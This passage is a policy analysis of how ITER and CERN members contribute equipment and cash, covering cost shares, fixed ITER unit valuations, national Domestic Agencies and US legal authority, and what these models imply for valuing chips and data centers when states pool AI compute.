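# In-kind hardware contributions to ITER and CERN as models for states pooling AI compute

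## What a contribution in kind is

States that build a large scientific facility together can contribute in cash or in kind. A contribution in cash is money that a member pays into the project's budget. A contribution in kind is goods, buildings, services or staff that a member supplies instead of money. If a village builds a hall, for example, one family might put 5,000 euros into the building fund while a local roofer supplies and fits the roof. The treasurer can spend only the family's money, and the villagers have to agree what the roof is worth and check that it fits the walls.

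Members contribute most of ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France, as parts rather than money. The US contribution includes the central solenoid, a superconducting magnet in the middle of the machine. The US government pays for the work and ships the magnet's parts to France. All of them had reached the site by February 2026, according to *Project Update* (2026), a fact sheet from US ITER, the American office for the project.

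Contributions in kind can include more than hardware. *In-kind Contribution Methodology* (Biljesko, Davidovic and colleagues, 2021), a guide for European research consortia, lists durable and consumable goods, services, the use of facilities that the giver keeps, and the work of seconded employees, whom one body lends to another while their original employment continues.

### ITER and CERN

China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia, the United States and Euratom, the European Union's atomic energy community, signed the ITER Agreement in Paris on 21 November 2006. They are building a reactor to test whether fusion, the joining of light atomic nuclei that powers the Sun, can serve as an energy source, though the reactor will not supply electricity. The treaty, published with the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application of the Agreement* (2006),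 created the ITER Organization, an international body with its own legal personality, to assemble, own and run the reactor. Under Article 8, members contribute in cash and in kind. Contributions in kind are components, equipment, materials and other goods and services that meet agreed technical specifications, plus seconded staff. Each member contributes through its own legal entity, called a Domestic Agency. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, nine tenths of contributions arrive as finished components, systems or buildings, and Europe, as host, bears nearly half the cost of construction. Assembly was still under way in June 2026, according to the ITER Organization's *38th ITER Council Meeting* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *ITER* (2025) gives 2039 as the date for full operation.

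CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is also a treaty body. Twelve states signed its founding convention, according to a CERN brochure, and it runs the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometer ring in which beams of protons collide. Its members pay mainly in cash, in shares that their Council approves each year. For 2026 CERN lists Germany at 20.4 percent, France at 13.0 percent (about 160 million Swiss francs) and Estonia at 0.17 percent (about 2 million), which implies a total of some 1.23 billion francs. For the current upgrade of the collider, CERN's *HiLumi LHC* (2026) records extra contributions from six member and associate states, including Italy and Spain, and from other countries including China, Japan, Canada and the United States. Many of these contributions are equipment, such as the several types of magnet that CERN's *Worldwide Collaboration* credits to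 Italian and Spanish institutes. If a partner fails to deliver, CERN can fall back on a large central budget, whereas ITER has no comparable reserve.

### Why states give equipment

The most obvious motive for contributing in kind is to keep the money at home. According to the Congressional Research Service, the United States contributed more than $2.9 billion to ITER from 2007 to 2023 through research, design and manufacturing for 12 of its systems. US ITER's *Industry Impact* (2026) counts more than 800 companies in 46 states that have taken part, which is good evidence of how widely the spending spread but poor evidence of what the companies gained. In *Very Large Research Infrastructures* (2023), the OECD, an intergovernmental body that studies economic policy, adds that giving in kind keeps the host country from reaping most of the benefit of everyone else's investment. Builders, suppliers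 and support staff tend to be local, so a project that collects cash spends a good deal of it near the site.

European officials call the expectation behind this *juste retour*, or fair return. CERIC-ERIC's *Finance*, a chapter in a handbook for managers of research facilities, defines it as the politically acceptable distribution of returns on what each partner put in, and recommends that partners agree at the start on how to monitor it.

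A project that collects cash can also meet that expectation. CERN, which does so, tracks what it calls a return coefficient for each member, which is the member's share of the value of supply contracts divided by its share of the budget. A state that pays 10 percent of the budget and whose firms win 8 percent of the supply contracts by value has a coefficient of 0.8. CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes anything below 1.00 as "poorly balanced". A cash project measures this return after it has placed the contracts, whereas a member that gives equipment knows in advance roughly how much of the work its own firms will get, because it chooses the firms.

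A second motive is learning. The ITER Organization says that making parts of this reactor prepares each member's laboratories and factories for the next one, a prototype meant to show electricity generation on an industrial scale. Every member also receives all the scientific results and intellectual property, whichever parts it built. The European Spallation Source (ESS), a neutron research facility in Sweden, makes a similar promise to its partners in *Advantages of In-Kind Contributions*, which mentions exclusive know-how and partners becoming pioneers in their fields. Both organizations depend on in-kind contributions and so have good reason to promote them. Their claim is still plausible, at least for parts that nobody has made before, because a firm that winds a superconducting magnet of record size learns things it would not learn by paying taxes toward one.

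Legislators also have reasons to prefer contributions in kind. A cash subscription goes into a general budget, while a legislator can visit a magnet and name the district that made it. Legislators also want to know the limits of their country's liability. According to the Congressional Research Service, when Congress authorized American participation in ITER in 2005, it required that the share of high-technology components made in the United States be at least proportionate to the country's financial contribution, and that the country not be responsible for cost overruns in components made elsewhere. Contributions in kind suit both conditions well, but they leave each member exposed to overruns on its own items, which can be a heavy burden for a difficult component.

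Project managers have their own reasons to accept equipment. In-kind contributions can bring in partners who would not have joined if they had to contribute cash, according to the OECD's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Sustainability of International Research Infrastructures* (2017), and they let each partner supply what it is best at. The OECD's later report concedes that in-kind contributions are sometimes not the cheapest way to build something, and that states make them anyway for the sake of diplomacy or a working relationship.

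The drawback is that parts from many makers have to arrive on time and fit together in one machine. The ITER Organization's *Sharing the ITER pie* describes how six Domestic Agencies made the superconducting cable for one set of large magnets, the toroidal field coils, then passed it to two others, or to their own colleagues, for winding. A delay at any cable maker could hold up a coil, and nobody overseeing the whole chain could cancel a contract as an ordinary customer could. Equipment may arrive late, or not at all if a partner leaves or runs out of money. The OECD reports that managers at ESS found a 35 percent in-kind share "just about manageable", and ITER's share is well over twice that.

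The center has little money of its own. It needs cash for local services and staff, and for expensive items that are essential but too dull for any partner to want to make. It also needs cash for design changes, because changing one component often forces changes to its neighbors. ITER's Director-General did not get a reserve fund for such changes until 2015, nine years after the members signed the treaty. Negotiators can make the shortage worse. CERIC-ERIC observes that talks about research facilities tend to focus on the cost of central coordination, because it is paid in cash, even when the in-kind contributions are much larger.

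### Chips, clusters and data centers

Training or using an AI model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions. An AI chip is a processor that does a great many of them at once. One chip is far too slow to train a large model, so engineers mount several, often eight, in a server, stack the servers in racks and connect the racks with a fast network to form a cluster, in which thousands of chips can work on a single task. The chips exchange partial results throughout a training run, so a slow connection or a failed part can hold up all the other chips. A data center is the building that houses one or more clusters, with its electricity supply, cooling, outside network lines and guards. Compute is the processing capacity that all this provides.

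A large AI project needs much more than chips. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, more than 50,000 American homes use on average, not counting the rest of the servers or the cooling. Almost all of that power turns into heat, which pumps and fans must constantly remove. The project also needs technicians to replace failed parts, engineers to keep the software running, and researchers to decide what to train.

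It also needs new chips every few years. According to CERIC-ERIC's handbook, a large purpose-built machine typically has one peak of investment, during construction, and at most one or two major upgrades in its lifetime. A computing center has frequent peaks as its owner renews the hardware, on top of steady spending on maintenance, salaries and electricity. This profile comes from an invented teaching case that predates today's AI clusters by a decade or so, but owners still have reason to renew their hardware because newer chips do far more work for the same electricity. A magnet that a state delivers to ITER should serve for as long as the reactor runs, whereas a delivery of chips loses much of its value within a few years, even if all the chips still work.

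The motives for giving equipment apply unevenly to AI compute. ITER's members mostly give equipment that their own industries have made, often for the first time. Very few countries have companies that can design or manufacture a leading AI chip, so most states that wanted to give chips would have to buy them abroad and would learn little about chipmaking. Buildings, electricity and skilled staff are easier to supply from home.

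Governments and researchers discuss pooling compute because the largest training runs cost more than most states can pay alone and a few companies, mostly American and Chinese, control much of the hardware. Several proposals exist for a joint project, which might give its members access to advanced AI and a say in how developers build and safeguard it.

A state that joined a project to pool AI compute could give it machines. It could provide a place to run them, with land, a building, a grid connection, cooling and perhaps staff. Or it could keep its own machines and give the project time on them, as states already do in the computing grid that serves the Large Hadron Collider.

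Law and accounting treat contributions of machines and of machine time very differently, though both may do the same calculations. Biljesko and colleagues distinguish durable assets, which the project comes to own, from expenses that a national body bears for the project's benefit while keeping what it owns. Single-site facilities usually receive durable assets, while networks of facilities in several countries usually rely on expenses borne by national bodies. An asset that the project owns belongs on its balance sheet. The project records time on someone else's machine as revenue and an equal cost, which cancel out and leave no asset at the end of the year. The project's auditors also cannot verify the value of that time, because they have no contract with the institution that provided it. That institution must therefore have its own auditors check the figures by a method that the project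 has approved.

The guide covers consortia under EU law, not AI, but the difference in control applies to AI compute too. A state that has promised machine time can stop providing it by closing an account, while a state that has handed over chips in another country would need that country's help to get them back. Providing a place to run machines falls in between, because a project may own every chip in a building and still depend on the host to keep the power on.

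## Setting each member's share and valuing what it gives

A joint project that accepts equipment has to decide what share each member owes and how much each piece of equipment counts toward that share. ITER's founders settled both before they signed the treaty, in three documents that their negotiators finished in Tokyo on 1 April 2006. The negotiators valued the project in *Value Estimates for ITER Phases*, divided that value among the members in *Cost Sharing for all Phases of the ITER Project*, and assigned the parts in *Common Understandings on Procurement Allocation*. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) reproduces all three documents.

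### Five elevenths and one eleventh

Europe owes 5/11 (45.5 percent) of the value of ITER's construction, and each of the other six members owes 1/11 (9.1 percent). The parties agreed that Europe, as host, would bear 50 percent and everyone else 10 percent. Those shares add up to 100 percent for a host and five others, which was the line-up until India joined the talks in December 2005, but to 110 percent for a host and six. The negotiators scaled the shares down, keeping the five-to-one ratio, and held the extra 10 percent in reserve. If the Director-General asks for it and the Council agrees unanimously, the members provide another 10 percent of the original estimate in the same proportions, which would bring Europe's total to half of that estimate and each other member's to a tenth.

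These shares apply only to construction. Once the reactor runs, Europe is to pay 34 percent of the yearly cost, Japan and the United States 13 percent each, and the other four members 10 percent each. If French authorities change their regulations after the first license application and this makes construction materially more expensive, Europe, as host, pays for the increase unless the change follows from new international standards.

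Article 6 of the treaty makes the shares much harder to change than the list of parts. The Council must be unanimous to change the overall cost sharing or, under Article 8, to update the value estimates. Moving a component from one member to another without changing the shares needs the consent of the members concerned and the approval of the Council, which votes if it can't reach consensus. Under the negotiators' draft rules for the construction phase, Europe has three votes, every other member has one, and a decision needs six of the nine. Europe can therefore win with three allies, and the other six members can outvote Europe if they all agree. The treaty requires votes to reflect contributions, but Europe owes 45 percent of the value and has only a third of the votes, because the negotiators did not want any member to dominate.

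### A price list in 1989 dollars

ITER values its members' contributions using cost estimates made before their shares were set. During the 1990s, Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States designed the reactor together, and their joint team of engineers estimated the cost of each part. The negotiators adopted those estimates, with adjustments for parts that several members would share. The total for construction was 3,577.7 thousand ITER units of account (kIUA): 3,020.7 for hardware, buildings and assembly, 477 for management and staff, and 80 for research during construction. Europe's share of this total is 1,626.2 kIUA, and each other member's is 325.2 kIUA.

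The negotiators then divided the hardware into about 90 packages, gave each a value and assigned it to one or more members.

| Package | Value (kIUA) | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Concrete buildings | 323.5 | Europe |
| Cable for the toroidal field coils | 215 | Japan 25%, Europe, Russia and South Korea 20% each, United States 8%, China 7% |
| Main vacuum vessel | 124.2 | Europe 80%, South Korea 20% |
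| Cable for the central solenoid | 90 | Japan |
| Assembly of the machine | 50.3 | ITER Organization, with members' cash |
| Central solenoid magnet | 39.6 | United States |

Japan receives more than twice as much credit for the cable in ITER's central solenoid as the United States receives for the magnet, which American officials present as a US contribution.

When assigning the packages, the negotiators considered what each party could and wanted to make. They gave the ITER Organization the packages that needed close coordination with the overall design or a lot of work on site. Members supply about 89 percent of the hardware by value, consistent with the nine tenths that the ITER Organization usually quotes. In-kind contributions make up a smaller share of the whole construction estimate, because much of the funding for staff and research is cash. The European Commission put that share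 at "more than 80%", including seconded staff.

Japan's allocation is twice that of any other member except Europe, although Japan owes the same 1/11 as South Korea or India. Europe and Japan had both wanted to host the reactor. When they agreed on the French site in June 2005, Europe promised to transfer part of the work it had committed to provide, worth about 10 percent of construction, to Japanese suppliers. The members could therefore accommodate a political bargain by reassigning parts, without renegotiating their shares.

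A thousand ITER Units of Account, or 1 kIUA, equal one million US dollars at January 1989 prices. Members' equipment is valued in kIUA, but they pay their cash contributions in euros, which accountants have to convert. They first adjust the sum for inflation back to January 1989, then convert it to dollars at that month's exchange rate. The euro did not exist in 1989, so this rate is a calculated one. As a hypothetical example, if prices had doubled since January 1989 and a euro had been worth 1.10 dollars then, a payment of 2 million euros would count as 1.1 kIUA.

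ITER could not value contributions by what members spent because, as the ITER Organization explains, manufacturing costs vary widely between countries, and exchange rates, wages and material prices shift over a decade of building. If Korean and European firms built identical sectors of the vacuum vessel and one cost twice as much, an account in real prices would record it as twice the contribution. Every member would then have a reason to report high costs and to demand the others' invoices. With fixed values in ITER Units of Account (IUA), both sectors earn the same credit and members don't need to share invoices. A member responsible for 9.1 percent of the reactor can measure its contribution by adding up the IUA values of what it supplies.

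### Three American items

The sum is easy to follow for a small contribution. In *Procurement Arrangement 5.5.P4.US.01* (Minihane, 2012), the United States agreed to supply two measuring instruments and the structure that holds them. One instrument measures the density of the plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, by sending laser beams through it. The other measures the plasma's temperature by detecting microwaves from its electrons. The structure fills an opening in the side of the reactor and will also carry a European camera system.

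The laser instrument counts for 1.72304 kIUA, the microwave instrument for 1.4432 and the structure for 1.28915:

1.72304 + 1.4432 + 1.28915 = 4.45539 kIUA

That is about 4.5 million dollars at 1989 prices, or 1.4 percent of what the United States owes for construction. The last decimal place stands for ten dollars. No estimate for a new kind of instrument could be that precise, but the extra digits are needed for bookkeeping because the values have to add up to the agreed shares. Parts worth 0.7 kIUA of the total are on a deferred schedule, and the United States receives credit in steps as it meets milestones.

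US ITER would receive 4.45539 kIUA for the three items whatever they cost. Congress would have to fund any overrun, and the United States would keep any saving. The same value also has to cover work that is hard to price in advance. For each instrument, the American side agreed to provide up to three person-years of commissioning with plasma in the machine, at no extra cost to the ITER Organization.

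Under the draft financial rules of 2006, a member that gives up supplying an item has to pay the ITER Organization the full cost of buying it, even if that exceeds the item's listed value. The Council has to approve the switch to cash, which the negotiators meant for exceptional circumstances.

### What the parts really cost

The American estimate began to rise before the treaty existed. According to *Estimated Cost of US Contribution to ITER* (2005), the Department of Energy first put the cost at 513 million dollars, roughly a tenth of the project's own estimate of 5 billion. After consulting American companies and others, it raised the figure to 792 million, including 101 million to run the US project office. A contingency of 132 million brought it to 924 million, all in 2002 dollars. Adding 198 million for price rises during construction brought the total to 1.122 billion, which the department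 expected to spend over eight years, ending in 2013.

The United States had contributed $2.9 billion (adjusted for inflation) to ITER by the end of 2023, and Congress appropriated another $240 million for fiscal year 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service. The US Department of Energy's *FY 2027 Congressional Justification* lists $200 million for 2025, $170.7 million for 2026 and a request of $77.5 million for 2027. The sums through 2026 total about $3.5 billion, roughly three times the 2005 estimate, although they mix adjusted and unadjusted dollars. US ITER expects to keep making hardware until December 2035. The share the United States owes, and will receive credit for, is still one eleventh.

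Europe's costs have risen further. The European Commission's *The ITER Project Status* (2017) gives the 2001 estimate of Europe's contribution as about 2.7 billion euros in 2008 prices, including 1.7 billion for equipment and buildings. In 2010 EU governments set a cap of 6.6 billion, also in 2008 prices, for the years to 2020. The cap also includes some related research and the running costs of Fusion for Energy, Europe's Domestic Agency, so the two figures are not fully comparable. By December 2015 Fusion for Energy estimated its overruns on in-kind contributions at more than 2 billion euros, which exceeds the original estimate for all of Europe's equipment and buildings, though the two amounts may be in prices of different years.

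According to the European Court of Auditors' *Annual report on EU joint undertakings* (2025), the Commission estimated in 2017 that Europe would spend a total of 18.2 billion euros, in 2017 prices, on ITER and associated activities up to 2035. The auditors consider the later estimate in Fusion for Energy's 2023 accounts much too low because it relied on assumptions from 2016. Fusion for Energy has since recalculated the estimate using a new project plan proposed in 2024, and the auditors warn that Euratom and France may be unable to sustain the "significantly higher" contributions. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reported in November 2025 that the new plan adds an estimated 4.2 billion euros to what Fusion for Energy needs from its funders.

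European manufacturers and managers are not to blame for all of this increase. The European Commission attributes much of it to design changes, most of which the ITER Organization initiated and the Domestic Agencies paid for. The buildings were affected most, because a change to almost any component could mean altering the room that had to hold it. Fixed values give a member good reason to keep its costs down, but they gave the ITER Organization little reason to avoid design changes.

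The negotiators had foreseen part of the problem. Their draft rules let a member ask the Council for a remedy if an approved design change raised its costs beyond a threshold, but the member had to prove the increase and show that it could not absorb the extra cost. The reserve fund of 2015 made compensation more regular. All members pay into it according to their construction shares, and it covers extra costs that Domestic Agencies incur when the ITER Organization changes a design. If a change costs Europe 10 million euros and the fund pays in full, Europe in effect bears about 4.5 million and each other member about 0.9 million. The Director-General manages the fund, which is finite, so the ITER Organization now has to weigh the cost of its own changes.

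Credit values can also change when the task does. The ITER Organization's *Domestic Agency Procurement Highlights*, from its report for 2020, describes yearly adjustments for refinements to Procurement Arrangements and for extra investments that result from approved project changes. A member therefore gets more credit if it agrees to supply more, but not if steel or labor becomes more expensive.

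Because of this system, nobody knows what ITER costs. The ITER Organization once put construction at about 13 billion euros by taking Europe's estimate and assuming that all the manufacturing took place in Europe. That figure is long out of date, and a newer one would have the same weakness. Europe provides 45 percent of the reactor by agreed value, but its share of the money spent could be well above or below that. The members accepted not knowing the real costs so that they would not have to audit one another, which has probably prevented many quarrels.

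### Putting a value on chips

A price list from 1989 can still be used because the value of a magnet relative to a building, or to another magnet, changes slowly. The relative value of chips changes much faster. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in a common 16-bit number format, and the H100, from 2022, reaches 989 trillion. The H100 also cost more, so speed per dollar rose less than speed per chip, but a state that bought in 2022 still got considerably more computing for its money than one that bought in 2020.

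How long chips remain useful is less clear. Large technology companies assume a lifetime for their servers so that they can spread the cost over several years of accounts, but their assumptions differ. In January 2025 Amazon shortened its figure for some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its figure for some of its own to five and a half. These figures cover many kinds of server and are a poor guide to when an AI chip will fail or when its owner will want to replace it. Five years is a reasonable working figure, and EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, also uses five-year terms for its machines.

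Suppose two states build a cluster together. State A gives 10,000 chips in year 0. In year 2, State B gives 10,000 chips that are twice as fast as State A's and cost the same. The project runs to the end of year 5, and all the chips work throughout.

Suppose members A and B each supply 10,000 chips at the same total price. B's chips are twice as fast, but they run for three years and A's run for five. If the members value hardware by price, the two have contributed equally. If they value it by speed, B provides two thirds of the capacity once both sets are running. If they value it by work done, calculated as chips × speed × years, A supplies 10,000 × 1 × 5 = 50,000 units and B supplies 10,000 × 2 × 3 = 60,000, or about 45% and 55% of the total.

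There is also a case for valuing early work more than late work, since the same calculation costs less to buy each year. In the example, the cost of a given amount of computing halves in two years. If the value of each unit of work falls smoothly at that rate, A's contribution is worth more than B's, by 56 to 44. When B's chips arrive, they do twice the work of A's, but each unit is worth half its original value. Both sets therefore start out producing the same value per year, but A's serves for two years longer.

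| What counts | A's share | B's share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 50% | 50% |
| Speed once both sets run | 33% | 67% |
| Work done, years 0 to 5 | 45% | 55% |
| Work done, valued at the cost of computing at the time | 56% | 44% |

Crediting each state with the price it paid for its hardware is simple, and treats a state that bought early no worse than one that bought late. But it rewards spending, so a state that negotiated a discount would get less credit than one that overpaid, and a state with its own chipmaker could gain credit by buying from it at an inflated price. ITER's founders avoided actual prices for much the same reasons.

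If a member's share depends on the computing speed it contributes, a member with a fixed budget does best to buy last, when its money buys the most. If every member waits, the project has no computer. Copying ITER's price list too literally would also reward waiting. If the members agreed that computing equal to 10,000 of today's chips was worth 100 units whenever it arrived, a member could earn its 100 units for half the money by delivering in year 2, and for a quarter by delivering in year 4.

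Counting work done rewards early delivery as well as speed and penalizes breakdowns, but the shares depend heavily on the end date. If the project stopped after year 4, each state would have 40,000 units. If the same chips ran to the end of year 8, A would have 40% of the total and B 60%. So B would want a long accounting period and A would want a short one, and they would have to agree on its length before either delivered anything.

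The last rule in the table seems the fairest of the four, and it can keep the most useful feature of ITER's system, agreeing on values in advance. Members could publish a tariff for each year, such as 100 units for a given amount of computing in the first year, 71 in the second and 50 in the third. They could then credit each member for the computing its machines made available, without anyone needing to see a purchase contract. As at ITER, each member would keep any savings from buying well and bear any loss from overpaying.

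The tariff could be wrong. Chip prices may fall faster than the members expect, or rise in a shortage, and an error of a few percent a year adds up. The members would need to revise the tariff every year or two, preferably only for machines not yet delivered, so that nobody lost credit already earned. They should also choose the voting rule for revisions carefully. If a revision needed unanimity, as changes to ITER's cost sharing do, any member that gained from an outdated tariff could keep it in place.

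Members would also have to define how to measure computing power. The H100's peak speed roughly doubles when it works with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, and a chip with a fast processor but little memory, or a slow connection to its neighbors, may do poorly on a large training run. Credit should therefore be based on tests of typical tasks rather than the manufacturer's figures. Contributors should receive credit when their chips are available, even if the project does not use them, and should not lose credit if the host's power fails.

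In a data center at the limit of its electricity supply, A's chips in year 4 use power that would let newer chips do several times as much work. The project might want to switch A's chips off while A still expects credit for them. A sensible agreement would let the project retire a machine early and set how much credit its giver keeps, a rule that ITER's founders hardly needed for magnets.

The largest distortion may come from adding the value of chips to the value of things that last much longer. Concrete buildings make up almost 11 percent of ITER's hardware by value, and Europe gets credit for them once, as Japan does for its cable, which is fair because both should last as long as the reactor. But suppose one state gives a data center worth 100 units that lasts 20 years, and another gives chips worth 100 units that last five. They start as equal partners, but the second state has to supply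 chips four times to keep the building full for 20 years. If each set costs the same, it will have contributed 400 units to the first state's 100. Valuing contributions by the year would show this difference from the start, because the project would credit the building with 5 units annually and the chips with 20.

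## The national agencies that buy and deliver the equipment

ITER's founders assigned each package of equipment to a member. Each member is a government or, in Europe's case, a community of governments, and needs an organization to place the orders. Article 8(4) of the treaty, in the text the European Commission published, requires each member to contribute through "an appropriate legal entity", its Domestic Agency, unless the Council agrees otherwise. Members may pay cash directly to the ITER Organization without the Council's approval.

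Article 7 suggests a reason for this rule, though the treaty does not state one. It makes the Director-General responsible for the quality and fitness of components, most of which the ITER Organization does not buy. With one agency per member, the Director-General deals with seven buyers instead of many hundreds of suppliers, and one agency is accountable for each item, whichever firm is at fault.

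Fusion for Energy's *Final Accounts 2025* describe how this works in Europe. The agency signs a Procurement Arrangement with the ITER Organization, then holds a tender and contracts a company. The company usually ships the finished item directly to the ITER Organization, which decides whether to accept it and then informs the agency. The agency is still legally responsible for the item. If a part is defective, the ITER Organization has to take the matter up with Fusion for Energy, which can then pursue the supplier under its own contract. Suppliers' complaints also go to the agency. In June 2025 a construction contractor claimed extra costs from Fusion for Energy, whose project managers agreed to cover part of them, up to 1.5 million euros.

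### Fusion for Energy

EU governments created Europe's Domestic Agency as a joint undertaking, a body with legal personality set up under EU or Euratom law to run a shared program. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 27 March 2007 establishing the European Joint Undertaking* (Decision 2007/198/Euratom) established it in Barcelona for 35 years. Its tasks are to provide Euratom's contributions to ITER and to the Broader Approach, a set of joint fusion projects with Japan, and to prepare for a demonstration reactor.

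Its members are Euratom, the EU member states, and any other country that has tied its fusion research to Euratom's and wants to join. The United Kingdom left in January 2020. Switzerland left at the end of that year and rejoined in January 2026. Each member has two seats on the Governing Board, one of which is for someone with scientific or technical expertise.

The board adopts a work program and a budget every year. Fusion for Energy's *Decision of the Governing Board Adopting the Single Programming Document*, from December 2025, allows the director to increase the budget for an action by up to 1 million euros or 10 percent, whichever is higher, without further board approval. No such increase may exceed 3 percent of the year's work program. The European Parliament then decides, on the Council's recommendation, whether to approve how the agency carried out its budget.

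The 2007 decision put the agency's needs at 9.65 billion euros up to 2041, including 7.65 billion from Euratom. In 2025 Euratom paid 635 million euros, France 134 million and the members other than Euratom 8.2 million in fees. The ITER Organization's reserve fund for design changes supplied another 5.8 million. France pays a fifth of Europe's contribution to construction, or 9.09 percent of the whole project. The United States and China each owe the same share, although France is not itself a party to the treaty.

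Some of this money then goes to Japan in yearly payments for work that Europe transferred to Japanese suppliers. In 2014 Europe promised another 75 million euros at Japan's request.

The decision explicitly allows Fusion for Energy to buy equipment and give it away. The agency's statutes list providing components, equipment and materials to the ITER Organization among its activities, and let it acquire and dispose of property. The decision also treats the agency as an international organization under EU procurement law, so it can run tenders under its own financial regulation.

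Fusion for Energy rarely holds the equipment it pays for. It recorded 650 million euros of operational expenses in 2025, but its fixed assets at the end of the year were worth about 750,000 euros, mostly computers and office equipment. The agency records the cost of a component as an expense as soon as it incurs it, because it will never use the component itself. According to the accounts, the supplier usually has economic ownership during manufacture.

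### The US ITER office

The United States made an office at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee its Domestic Agency instead of creating a new body. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory, and a private company, UT-Battelle, runs it under contract. US ITER's *2025 ITER Project* (2025) lists the Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory and the Savannah River laboratory as partners. In the 2012 arrangement for measuring instruments, Minihane names the office as "acting as the United States Domestic Agency", with its project manager as signatory. The office has little legal standing of its own, but the other members seem not to have objected.

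The office's authority begins with section 972 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005. The original text, in the U.S. Code (2014), let the Secretary of Energy negotiate an agreement if it met several conditions. Besides meeting the conditions on American manufacturing and foreign cost overruns, the agreement had to clearly define the US financial contribution and give the United States full access to the data, a fair share of the experiments and a role in all collective decisions.

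Congress also delayed the spending. The department could not spend federal money on construction until it had sent Congress four documents and waited:

- the agreement itself (120 days)
- a report on ITER's management, with a fixed dollar estimate of the cost to the United States (120 days)
- a report on how to pay for ITER without cutting other science programs (60 days)
- a plan for American scientists' participation (60 days)

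"Construction" included buying or making parts specifically designed for ITER but not designing them, so engineers could start work while Congress read the reports.

The treaty entered into force in October 2007. A month later, President George W. Bush's *Executive Order 13451* (2007) granted the ITER Organization the privileges and immunities of an international organization under American law. The order cites the 2005 act and the department's yearly appropriations as the authority for US participation.

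Congress rewrote the section in 2020 and added new sums in 2022. The current text, in the *Science* part of the U.S. Code, authorizes American participation in building and running ITER as agreed to under the treaty. It also authorizes $419 million for fiscal year 2024, $415 million for 2025 and $371 million for 2026, about $1.2 billion in total. An authorization only permits Congress to appropriate money, and Congress appropriated about $611 million for those three years, roughly half the authorized amount.

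The Department of Energy passes the money to Oak Ridge National Laboratory under the department's contract with UT-Battelle. *Modification No. M185* added an ITER clause to that contract in April 2008. UT-Battelle agreed to set up the project office, receive and manage the funds, and sign the documents needed for day-to-day management on behalf of the Domestic Agency, which the department heads. The clause remains, renumbered, in the laboratory's *Conformed Prime Contract Through Modification 1293* (2023).

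According to the Congressional Research Service, the department also puts the US contribution to ITER through its approval process for capital projects above $50 million, though it doesn't have to. In January 2017 it approved the budget, schedule and start of construction for the hardware needed for the reactor's first plasma. In December 2023 it put the total cost to the United States at $6.5 billion, with completion in 2040.

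Much of the ITER clause concerns inventions. If a member's agency or supplier invents something for ITER, the Department of Energy's *Annex of Information and Intellectual Property*, a copy of the treaty's own annex, requires that member to license it free to the other members for publicly funded fusion research. For commercial fusion, the member must offer a license on terms at least as good as anyone else gets. A supplier has no contract with other members such as China or Russia, so its contract with the laboratory has to impose these duties. UT-Battelle must put ITER's patent and data terms into every subcontract for research or development, and into any other that produces technical data, however far down the supply chain. Standard terms from October 2025, including Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Exhibit 9RDF ITER Technical Data* (2025) and *Exhibit 1C ITER Patent Rights Retention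 by Seller* (2025), still include these terms.

### The other five agencies

| Member | Domestic Agency | Legal form | Parent body |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | China International Nuclear Fusion Energy Program Execution Center | Public institution | Ministry of Science and Technology |
| India | ITER-India | Project of the Institute for Plasma Research, an autonomous institute | Department of Atomic Energy |
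| Japan | National Institutes for Quantum Science and Technology | National research and development agency | Ministry of Education, Culture, Sports, Science and Technology |
| Russia | Project Center ITER | Private institution founded by a state corporation | Rosatom, the state nuclear corporation |
| South Korea | ITER Korea | Part of the Korea Institute of Fusion Energy, a government-funded institute | Ministry of Science and ICT |

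India, Japan, South Korea and the United States assigned the buying and delivery of ITER equipment to research institutes, while China, Russia and Europe set up dedicated bodies. The ITER Organization does not seem to mind much which kind of agency a member uses, as long as it has the authority to sign agreements and the money to pay for the equipment. Japan, whose allocation is the largest after Europe's, has concluded 90 percent of its Procurement Arrangements, according to the ITER Japan Domestic Agency's *In-kind Procurement for Japan*.

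### One item from budget to delivery

The American contributions to ITER include a set of control cubicles, which are cabinets of equipment that control and protect the high-voltage part of the network supplying the site with steady power. US ITER's *Final Delivery Report for SSEN HV Control and Protection (Control Cubicles)* (2015) lists the items and records their delivery and acceptance.

The money came from the yearly appropriation for ITER, which was $162 million for 2013 and $255 million for 2014, in 2023 dollars. The department passed it to UT-Battelle, whose contract also allowed the office to sign on behalf of the Domestic Agency. The Procurement Arrangement for the cubicles set out what the United States had to supply.

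A company that runs a national laboratory finds suppliers through its own purchasing system rather than as a federal agency would. The department reviews that system, which has to use competition effectively. The treaty's annex separately requires all members to follow appropriate public procurement procedures. The supplier contract sets the specification, price, place of delivery and, where they apply, the ITER terms on patents and data.

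Ownership of the cubicles could not pass to the ITER Organization without permission from Congress. Under the department's standard terms for its laboratories, goods that a contractor buys at government expense become federal property as soon as the vendor hands them over, and the US Constitution gives Congress the power to dispose of federal property.

Neither version of section 972 mentions gifts of equipment, but permission to make them is probably implied. In 2005 Congress allowed the department to negotiate an agreement and, after the waiting periods, to spend money on components designed for ITER, which would have little use elsewhere. The current text is clearer because it authorizes participation on the treaty's terms, and under Article 8 of the treaty, the ITER Organization's resources include components.

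Europe's explicit wording is the safer model because many governments restrict gifts of public property. Germany's federal budget code, for example, lets the government dispose of assets only at full value unless the budget allows an exception. An auditor is unlikely to object to the gift of a magnet that fits only one machine. But AI chips are easy to sell and have many other public uses, so a ministry that relied on an implied power to give them to an international body could be asked to justify the gift.

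The recipient must also be able to own what it receives. Article 5 of the treaty gives the ITER Organization the legal capacity to acquire, hold and dispose of property in every member's territory. A joint AI project without legal personality could not own chips, so a member or a company would have to hold them on its behalf.

### What a state needs before it can give chips

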